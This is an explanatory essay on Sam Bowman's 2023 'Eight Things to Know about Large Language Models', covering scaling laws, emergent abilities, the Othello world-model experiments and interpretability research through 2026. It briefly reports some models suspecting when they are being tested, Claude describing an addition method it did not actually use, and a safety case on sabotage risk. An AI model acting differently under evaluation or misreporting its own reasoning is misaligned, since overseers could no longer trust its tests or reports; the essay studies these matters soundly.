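# Sam Bowman's "Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models" and its reception

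## What is "Eight Things to Know", and why did Sam Bowman write it?

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), by Samuel Bowman, is a short survey essay that makes eight claims about the technology behind ChatGPT. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually adapt it to follow instructions. Bowman, a New York University (NYU) professor on sabbatical at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the essay for the policymakers, advocates and scholars who had begun to pay attention to LLMs in the preceding months.

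The essay appeared on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 2 April 2023, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship. ChatGPT had been public for four months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 less than three weeks earlier, and an open letter calling for a pause in the largest training runs had come out days earlier. Bowman calls the letter controversial but neither backs nor opposes it.

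### How developers made an LLM in 2023

Much of the cost came from pretraining. The network takes in text one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word) and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word that did come next would get a higher probability in similar contexts. It repeats this throughout the training text, which for the largest models is more than a trillion words long.

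Researchers measure progress with the pretraining loss, which they compute on text the model has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave to the word that followed. A word given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. A lower result is better. The formula has no term for truth, helpfulness or any particular skill.

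A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and that is all it does. Given a request for a poem about autumn, it might well produce three more requests for poems. To get useful work out of it, Bowman explains, developers used one or more of three methods:

- Prompting, in the original sense: the user writes an incomplete text whose likely continuation does the job, such as "The translation of 'cat' in French is".
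- Supervised fine-tuning: people write good answers, and the developers train the model further to match them.
- Reinforcement learning: people judge the model's outputs, and training strengthens or weakens its behaviours according to those judgements.

Prompting in the looser sense, typing an instruction to a chatbot, works only because developers have already fine-tuned the model to respond to instructions.

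Bowman had discussed the same division a few weeks earlier with the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2023). In pretraining, he said, developers teach the model how language and the world work but give it almost no information about what they want from it. In the second part, which he called alignment, they tell it what they want and add almost nothing to its general ability. Potts objected that this sounded like a grand name for ordinary engineering, and that it left open whose wishes the model should be aligned with. Bowman agreed that this last question was a real one. He said technical researchers tend to leave it to people working on AI governance, and he was not sure he fully agreed with splitting the problem that way.

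Still, the split explains why Bowman can be optimistic about what LLMs can do but pessimistic about controlling them. In this view, ability comes mostly from the long, expensive first stage, while control has to come from the later one, whose tools he calls "highly imperfect".

### The eight claims

In the essay's order, and in plainer words than Bowman's:

1. Spending more on the same basic recipe makes LLMs more capable, to a degree that developers can predict, even if nobody invents a new design.
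2. Nobody can predict in the same way which particular skills a larger model will have, and many important ones turn up unplanned.
3. LLMs often seem to form, and use, internal representations of the world that their text is about.
4. Developers have no reliable technique for steering what an LLM does.
5. Experts cannot yet explain an LLM's behaviour from its inner workings.
6. LLMs learn mainly by imitating human writing, but they can still do better than humans at a task.
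7. The values an LLM expresses need not be those of its makers, or those of the web text it learned from.
8. A short session with an LLM is poor evidence, because one failure does not show that it lacks an ability and one success does not show that it has it.

These claims differ in kind and in how easily later developments could overturn them. The two about steering and interpretation describe the state of the art in early 2023, so a new technique could make them false. A few good examples are enough to establish that LLMs can outdo humans at some task, or can express values that differ from their training text, and later progress can hardly undo that. The claim about predictable returns is the most open to refutation, since every new generation of models tests it. The warning about brief interactions is advice on how to weigh evidence.

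Two of the eight claims are also in some tension. Bowman denies that anyone can reliably steer LLMs, then writes that their values are open to "a good degree of control by their developers". Both can be true if "reliably" is read strictly, since training can change how a model usually behaves without guaranteeing how it will behave in a case nobody tried. Bowman says roughly this when he adds that the methods for shaping values can fail in surprising ways. But a legislator who read only the headings could easily come away with two opposite ideas.

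### From phonology to AI safety

Bowman earned a BA in linguistics at Chicago in 2011 and a PhD at Stanford in 2016, according to the trade publication The Next Platform (2023). He started at Stanford as a phonologist, studying the sound systems of languages. He told Potts, one of his two doctoral advisers, that he turned towards computing because of early work on neural networks that were starting to do interesting things with sentences, including a guest lecture on the subject in Potts's class.

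He wanted to test whether such a network understood what a sentence means. He chose a task called natural language inference, which is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The best existing set of examples, written by experts, had about a hundred items, far too few to train on. So Bowman hired people online, showed each of them a sentence, and asked for three more, one for each relation. To avoid teaching them semantics, he told them to think of the sentences as photo captions, though there were no photos. Two sentences contradicted each other if they could not plausibly describe the same photo. The workers produced most of the collection of about 500,000 sentence pairs in eight to ten weeks. Neural networks at first only matched older statistical methods on it, but within a few months they had begun to do better.

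After moving to NYU, he helped build harder tests, but they did not stay hard. One, MultiNLI, drew on ten kinds of English but let systems train on only five, to see whether the other five would expose shallow learning. Systems scored about as well on the unfamiliar kinds, and Bowman told Potts he still didn't really know why. GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, included a set of pronoun puzzles so difficult that early papers left it out as impossible. Not long afterwards, better-trained versions of much the same systems were making progress on it. Potts recalled that systems improved even faster on SuperGLUE, GLUE's tougher successor.

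Watching this happen to his own tests probably made Bowman distrust confident statements about what language models cannot do. In 2022 he published a paper warning colleagues against understating what their systems could do. He also admitted his own misjudgments. At a summer workshop, two colleagues proposed training small classifiers, now called probes, to read facts about language from a large network's internal activity. Bowman thought it a side issue and more or less told them to do it on their own time. Such probes later provided some of the evidence for his claim that LLMs represent the outside world.

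His interest in safety became public around the same time. In a post on his NYU blog, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with language), he called the technology's downside risk "potentially catastrophic" and announced a new research group, which became the NYU Alignment Research Group. He also helped survey language researchers' opinions on such questions. He described the group to Potts as an attempt to connect people who called their work alignment, many of them at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with the academic researchers in language technology and responsible AI who often distrusted them.

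He thought both sides had earned some of that distrust. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Bowman complained that "clumsy, arrogant presentations of the basic arguments for concern" were putting academics off. He also told Potts that capable researchers risked not being taken seriously if they refused to engage with real progress. The essay reads like an attempt to avoid both faults, since it has almost no science-fiction scenarios and many citations.

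Bowman's research leave from NYU began in the summer of 2022. In February 2023 he talked to Potts about doing more with policy people as the sabbatical ended, but his current homepage describes a long-term leave from NYU and a job in technical AI safety at Anthropic, and dates his leadership of the NYU group to 2022–24. He was a visiting academic when he wrote about Anthropic and other companies in April 2023, and is now a senior researcher there. MATS, a research training programme, describes him in *Sam Bowman* as leading a research group at Anthropic on alignment and AI welfare, with a focus on evaluation. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described a six-month project to assess whether the company's model Claude Opus 4 could cause catastrophic harm through sabotage.

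### What the essay set out to do, and what it left out

Bowman announced the essay on his NYU blog, where he wrote that he wanted "the full force of government and civil society" involved in deciding what to do with LLMs. He aimed to cover points that bear on those decisions and that a newcomer might miss. He had considered the title "Eight Ways that Large Language Models are a Weird Technology", which is arguably better, since most of the claims describe a way LLMs differ from ordinary software.

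Bowman presented the essay as a survey. All the evidence and most of the arguments came from other people's work, and he asked readers to cite those sources: "When in doubt, cite them, not me." In the essay itself, he describes the eight claims as views "reasonably widely shared" among the researchers who develop LLMs, "largely based in private labs". He gives no poll or count to support this and relies on his own understanding of the field, though he was well placed to know. In a closing discussion, he also makes forecasts about AI agents and growing risks, and he labels that part more speculative and not necessarily a common view.

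On who should decide, he is clear. Scholars, advocates and lawmakers from outside the core technical community are best placed to lead, and he did not mean the claims to be "normative in any significant way". He also sets three subjects aside:

- whether LLMs "understand" language, or can properly be said to know or try things;
- whether they could be conscious or have rights;
- whether their rapid progress is good, and what anyone should do about it.

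He drops the first two because people can judge whether a system is effective, reliable or improving without settling whether it resembles a human mind. This is a sensible way to keep the essay short, but he does not keep the subjects out entirely. When he discusses steering, he writes that current methods cannot even make a model "*try*" to behave well, and has to add a hedge in brackets about whether it has knowledge at all. His claim about inner representations is also very close to the dispute over understanding. He also ends one part of the discussion with a value judgement that few readers would call neutral, when he says he expects the field will need stricter standards for safety and oversight.

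The title page lists both NYU and Anthropic, which sells LLMs, as Bowman's affiliations. This doesn't make the paper's claims wrong, but it is a reason to check them against work from elsewhere, as Bowman himself told people to do. He notes that predictable returns to scale help research teams win funding for training runs that cost many millions of dollars. He also picks out constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles, as a method that outside bodies could influence and regulators could use, without mentioning at that point that the method is Anthropic's own. The claims that nobody can reliably steer or interpret LLMs look less like salesmanship, although they also fit the outlook of a company that presents itself as unusually worried about safety.

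Bowman thanks Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt for funding, as well as Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and the US National Science Foundation. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, contributed an editor's time. He adds that he used LLMs only to explore minor choices of wording and framing.

### A draft and a roundtable

Bowman called the text a draft when he announced it on the NYU blog, and said he had been working on it for a couple of months. It first circulated as a preprint, which was normal for the field. Bowman considers this one of the field's weaknesses, and warns that many of the most cited papers on LLMs have not appeared in peer-reviewed venues.

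Bowman begins his acknowledgements by crediting "AI Futures", an online panel held on 16 February 2023, probably while he was drafting the paper. It was organised by Critical AI, an initiative at Rutgers University that also runs a journal of the same name. According to Rutgers' *AI FUTURES* (2023), the other speakers were two humanities scholars and the co-founder of a start-up, and the topic was what LLMs would do to human writing. New York City's schools had recently banned ChatGPT. The audience was inclined to be sceptical of technology companies' claims. Critical AI's *Events* (2021) shows that the initiative had hosted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about LLMs, three months earlier. In their guidance for authors in Duke University Press' *Critical AI*, the editors warn that "artificial intelligence" has served as a marketing term amid widespread hype. Their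 associate editors include the linguist Emily Bender, whose work Bowman cites on whether LLMs can be said to understand anything.

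## Can anyone foresee what a larger model will be able to do?

Before paying for a very large training run, a company can forecast the model's pretraining loss rather well, but it is much harder to forecast whether the model will write working code or solve a logic puzzle. Bowman's first two claims describe this difference in predictability, and researchers still disagree about how large it is.

### Loss falls on schedule

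The forecasts rest on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs. One common form is:

L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−b)

L is the pretraining loss and C is the computation used in training. L₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation was used, since even a perfect predictor could not always guess the next word of a text. The rest, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss, and researchers estimate a and b from the smaller runs.

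If b is 0.05, for example, a thousandfold increase in computation reduces the reducible loss to 1000^(−0.05), or about 71%, of its original value. Halving it takes about a millionfold increase. Although these returns are poor, they are steady enough to use in planning.

Bowman's main example is GPT-4. OpenAI trained a series of small models, which together took about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 needed, and extrapolated their trend to forecast GPT-4's loss accurately. The trend runs from a prototype that used one ten-billionth of GPT-4's computation up to GPT-4 itself.

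Bowman compares three earlier OpenAI models to show the practical effects of scale. The original GPT could label text but could not generally write coherently. GPT-2 wrote fairly well and could follow simple instructions to a limited extent, and GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language tasks. Training GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation as training the original GPT, along with far more text and parameters. The design hardly changed, and most of the new engineering went into making such large computations possible.

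### "Even without targeted innovation"

It's easy to read too much into this phrase in Bowman's heading. His evidence supports the claim that scale alone lowers loss, but it doesn't establish that scale alone explains why LLMs have improved. Later work suggests that other factors also contributed.

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about LLMs, objected that developers had usually enlarged their models and their training data at the same time, so nobody could tell which had caused the improvement. Developers had also started cleaning their data, and better text gives a model more knowledge rather than more computation.

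Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate these influences. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that the main value of new designs may have been to make huge training runs possible.

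Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covered finished commercial models as well. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(computation) + q

where q stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, since within each family the recipe stayed the same and only the scale changed. Among the leading models, q rose by about 0.297 a year. This means that the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year in total, so better algorithms would account for a little over half. But the three families gave very different values of k, and the plausible range for the yearly factor runs from 1 to 50.

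Kaplan (2026) goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. This is a notable concession from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, because he is the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper that Bowman cites first. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Outsiders can't fully check either statement, and Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient.

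It may not be possible to cleanly divide the credit for gains between new designs and larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a new design saves 10% at one scale but makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger, and neither the design nor the larger scale would have done much alone.

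Much of the progress since 2023 also came from training done after pretraining, where the scaling laws Bowman described do not apply. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz (2026) noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the products got much better over those almost three years. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Among open-weight models, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast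 as the best models' capability overall.

By early 2025 some people doubted that further pretraining would improve models much. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited growing evidence that it "may be hitting a wall". OpenAI's data suggest otherwise. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka (2026) also rejects the idea of a plateau in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI's graph is weaker evidence for scaling laws than it could be, because it plots loss against date instead of computation and so mixes the effects of larger runs and better methods. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes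 that its test set is small.

In its narrow form, the first claim has held up. Something similar may be true of reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 for "sustained log-linear climbs", meaning that performance keeps rising by similar amounts each time training grows by the same factor. This is the company's description of its own model, but the same kind of regularity made pretraining easy to fund.

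### Which skills, and when?

Bowman writes that a laboratory training a larger LLM is "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting something valuable but doesn't know what. OpenAI seems to have discovered only after training GPT-3 that the model could learn a new task from a handful of examples. Several months after GPT-3's release, researchers found that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

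Bowman's more systematic evidence comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. He presents the paper's results on the 202 tasks of BIG-Bench, a broad collection of LLM tests. Performance tended to rise with scale overall, but on individual tasks it could rise gradually, jump, stay level, get worse or go up and down.

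A model's overall accuracy can rise smoothly even when some of its skills improve suddenly. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, treats overall accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracy at many separate skills, such as grammar. If each skill has a tiny weight, a sudden gain in one barely changes the total.

Bowman also describes a forecasting contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt wrote up. In summer 2021 the organisers gave professional forecasters access to experts, plenty of evidence and a cash incentive, and asked them to predict the best LLM performance on two tasks in each of the next four years. A year later, results had already far exceeded the consensus forecast for 2024. In early 2023 GPT-4 beat the 2025 forecast on the one task for which OpenAI had reported a score. The contest covered only two tasks, and it does not quite test Bowman's second claim, because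 the forecasters knew which skills to think about and misjudged how fast models would improve at them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave the best-known reply to Wei and colleagues in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95 as models grow, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.80^10, or 11%, to 0.95^10, or 60%. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 100 tokens, the same improvement raises the chance from practically zero to 0.6%, and a further rise to 0.99 per token raises it to 37%. A plot of whole-answer accuracy would therefore stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise sharply.

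Wei answered in 2023 that people care about whole answers. A program with one wrong token, for example, may not run at all. This answer seems to me incomplete for Bowman's readers, because the smooth measure is still useful. A forecaster could extrapolate it and convert the result into an estimate of how often whole answers will be right.

OpenAI had done something close to this before Bowman's essay came out. Besides the loss, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation. The developers extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. The forecasts worked well except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. Bowman's claim that predicting specific skills is "largely"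 impossible therefore needs its qualifier. But as Rogers and Luccioni observe, OpenAI knew in advance which test it wanted to predict and worked to make its scaling predictable. Nobody had planned the BIG-Bench results that way.

Rogers and Luccioni have a more basic complaint about the word "emergent", which they found researchers using in at least four senses. If it means a sharp jump in ability, there are too few model sizes to show whether one occurs. When a developer releases models with 13, 70 and 150 billion parameters, models of intermediate sizes might well reveal a smooth curve. If it means an ability the model did not learn from its data, someone would have to search the training text for anything that could have taught it to confirm this, and no good method for that exists. If it only means an ability that surprised the developers, training an LLM is "a very expensive method to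 discover what data exists on the Web".

This is a good argument against treating emergence as a mysterious property of large networks. It is weaker against Bowman's claim, which is mainly that new abilities come as a surprise. A government worried about a dangerous skill has the same problem whether the skill came from a deep change in the network or from a forgotten web forum in the training data.

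Forecasting has become more systematic since then. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares methods that predict a benchmark score directly from computation or release date with methods that first predict a general measure of capability. Ho and colleagues also go through a general measure. In their model,

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α sets its steepness. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The S shape matters because most tests go through a flat stretch, a steep one and another flat one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the newsletter Understanding AI gives scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. The practical ceiling is about 93%, because some of the questions are faulty.

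A single score for general capability explains much of the variation in benchmark results, but it doesn't capture specialisation. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains harder for code. If so, some important skills are less of a by-product than they were in 2023, because developers now aim for them.

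Extrapolation can also fail when methods change. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have been slightly too low for the following year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

The new loss figures from OpenAI have not made it possible to predict a model's skills from its loss. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), in a Chinese-language report for DoNews, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason effectively in written steps, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody knows what they will be or has tests for them yet. In a comment that Mowshowitz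 quotes, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Better than the people it imitates

Bowman gives two reasons why an LLM could write better than humans even though it learns by imitating their writing.

One reason LLMs can outperform people is the amount of text they train on. An LLM may train on more than a trillion words, over 10,000 times as many as a person encounters by adolescence, so it can combine facts that no single reader would have come across. (Bowman's footnote puts the adolescent's total at "tens of thousands of words", presumably a slip for tens of millions, which would fit the ratio.) The other reason is reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without requiring anyone to write one first. For example, a person can recognise a better summary than they could write. Bowman compares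 this with the training that made computers superhuman at Go.

Bowman's 2023 examples of LLMs outperforming people were modest. LLMs were much better at guessing the next word of a text, a skill people rarely need, and people had taught them to do some simple tasks more accurately than people could. Rogers and Luccioni doubted how far the comparison with Go applied. They argued that a Go program can generate new knowledge by playing, while an LLM depends on material that people have created, so its data limits how much computation can improve it.

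Much better examples have since come from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. A few months before OpenAI's proof, an AI model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely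 to find it.

These results largely refute the objection that LLMs can only recombine what people already know, at least where a computer can check the answer. In training, a model can be rewarded for a correct proof that nobody has written before because a proof checker can verify it, much as the rules of Go determine who has won.

Office work has no such checker, and LLMs do worse at it. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. These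 results don't contradict Bowman, who claimed only that human performance on a task isn't an upper bound for LLMs. But they do mean that a superhuman result in mathematics is a poor guide to how well an LLM will do an ordinary research job.

### A few minutes with a chatbot

An LLM that gives a silly answer can often do the task if the question is worded differently, so a user may wrongly conclude from one failure that it can't. When Kojima and colleagues (2022), whom Bowman cites, added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, the same model's accuracy on a standard set rose from about 18% to 79%.

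Even if one LLM consistently fails a task no matter how the task is worded, another may be able to do it. The essay cites Bowman's 2022 warning to colleagues, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, for this point. He allows, though, that some failures reflect real weaknesses. In 2023, for instance, LLMs still had systematic trouble with negation, and he saw few grounds for predicting when that would end.

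Success can be just as misleading, because the model may have seen the answer during training. Rogers and Luccioni call this contamination and give many examples. One public index listed 375 cases across different benchmarks and models, and GPT models scored higher on old benchmarks than on new ones. Writing new questions only partly solves the problem, because a new question can still closely resemble something in the training text. Researchers at Microsoft used newly written tests to conclude that GPT-4 had an advanced grasp of other people's beliefs, but at least two later studies concluded the opposite.

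Some of this applies to Bowman's own evidence. He cites GPT-4's results on professional exams as a sign of what scaling can achieve, but critics soon questioned its much-publicised bar exam score, citing OpenAI's evaluation method and possible contamination. He also holds that positive results "on well-designed measures" are much more reliable than negative ones. That is probably right, but before 2023 few public benchmarks could have met that standard, because developers were training on so much of the web.

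Longer tests help, but they have not solved the problem. Rogers and Luccioni cite an evaluation in which all 30 LLMs were sensitive to prompt formatting and the choice of examples. In late 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still wrote, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, and some models now suspect when someone is testing them. Benchmarks can also give consistent results and still miss a difference that matters to users. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but when Epoch's staff graded the two models' work by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

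## What do models represent inside, and can developers read and steer them?

Benchmark scores measure how an LLM handles the questions it was tested on. Knowing what the model bases its answers on would help predict how it will handle other questions. Bowman's third claim is that LLMs often seem to use internal representations of the world. If so, developers could read those representations and perhaps adjust them.

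Bowman gives several kinds of evidence that models represent the world internally. The numbers that models store for colour words reflect how people perceive colour. Models keep track of where things are as a story progresses. A version of GPT-4 that had never seen an image could write instructions for drawing a unicorn, although Bowman warns that this example may be cherry-picked. He thought the LLMs of 2023 did this "only weakly and sporadically" and expected larger ones to do it more reliably.

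### The Othello experiment

The clearest example on Bowman's list is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on records of Othello games. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. One move can therefore flip many discs, and a list of moves doesn't record which ones.

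Researchers trained the network only on such lists, without the rules or any indication that there was a board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. It learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones. In the larger of two collections, with about 20 million games, a program chose every move at random from the legal options.

After the network was trained on that collection, only about one in 10,000 of its top predictions was an illegal move. Memorization can't explain this, because there are far too many possible games. The researchers also removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and a network trained on the remaining games still predicted legal moves almost perfectly in the games they had removed.

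They then trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares. Similar probes misclassified roughly a quarter of squares when trained on a network with random parameters.

The probes' success did not show that the network used the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful probe might be computing the position itself, and a network can carry information that its later computation never uses. To test this, the researchers changed the network's internal activity partway through a prediction until the probes read one chosen disc as the other colour, and then let the network finish. If it was using the board, its predictions should now fit the altered position, and they did. Over 1,000 test cases, the network wrongly included or left out an average of about 0.1 moves per position,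 compared with 2.7 without the edit. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach.

Li's team had needed fairly complex probes. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe works if it is trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. Earlier researchers had been looking for the right information in the wrong terms, which is a useful warning for anyone trying to read a network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also supports the idea of an internal board.

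### Good predictions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a network can predict very well without a coherent internal model of what it is predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' answers contained streets that do not exist, some of them passing over other streets. When the researchers forced detours at 1% of turns, accuracy in one test fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

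Their tests check whether a network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same junction, as it should if it has a proper map. An Othello network trained on random games did well by this standard, while one trained on championship games did badly, probably because random games include the foolish moves that experts avoid and so show much more of the game's structure. Most of the text an LLM learns from is closer to the championship games, because people write with a purpose.

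*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), also led by Vafa, turns the idea into a general test. It defines a world model as a set of states and a function φ that gives every input x a state φ(x). In Othello, x is the list of moves and φ(x) is the board. A new task fits the world model if the right answer depends on the state alone:

y = g(φ(x))

The researchers adapt a trained network to a new task with a few examples and study how it answers for other inputs. A network that has learned the world model should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state. When the researchers took a network that predicted planetary orbits very accurately and adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems.

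These were all small networks, each trained on a single kind of data, so neither Li's success nor Vafa's failures apply directly to LLMs. Bowman wrote only that LLMs "often appear" to use such representations, and that still seems right. But giving good directions doesn't show that an LLM has an accurate internal map.

### Can anyone read the network?

Bowman's fifth claim is that experts cannot yet interpret the inner workings of LLMs. He writes that any attempt to explain an LLM's behaviour precisely is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand", because the model has hundreds of billions of connections between its artificial neurons. He adds that several interpretation techniques that once looked insightful turned out to be badly misleading, and that a model's own account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

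A neuron in a neural network is a unit that outputs one number, its activation. Researchers had hoped to label neurons one at a time, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

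Interpretability researchers therefore began to train a second network to separate the concepts. Anthropic (2025) describes first finding "features", the interpretable building blocks of a computation, and then tracing the circuits through which they interact. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace ran from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is the same kind of evidence as Li's edited boards. Another trace supports Bowman's warning about self-explanation. Claude added two numbers by estimating the total along one path and computing the last digit along another, but when asked how it had done so, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

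This was real progress on a question Bowman had called almost hopeless. But Anthropic got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and explaining a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the second network is often unnecessary. Cammarata had helped to find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. In Cammarata's view, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began by detecting one thing and expanded from there. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI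 project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a stricter judge might count as separate jobs.

In a more rigorous follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy which passages would make the neuron fire. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the alternatives were random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix concepts.

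Outside Goodfire, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a circuit requires no more neurons than it does trained features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron fires for two unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

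The parts are more readable than almost anyone thought in 2023, but there are still a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to keep its pretraining loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for every word of a long answer, so Bowman's phrase "for any human" still holds. The practical hope is that AI agents will do the reading, but then someone has to check the agents.

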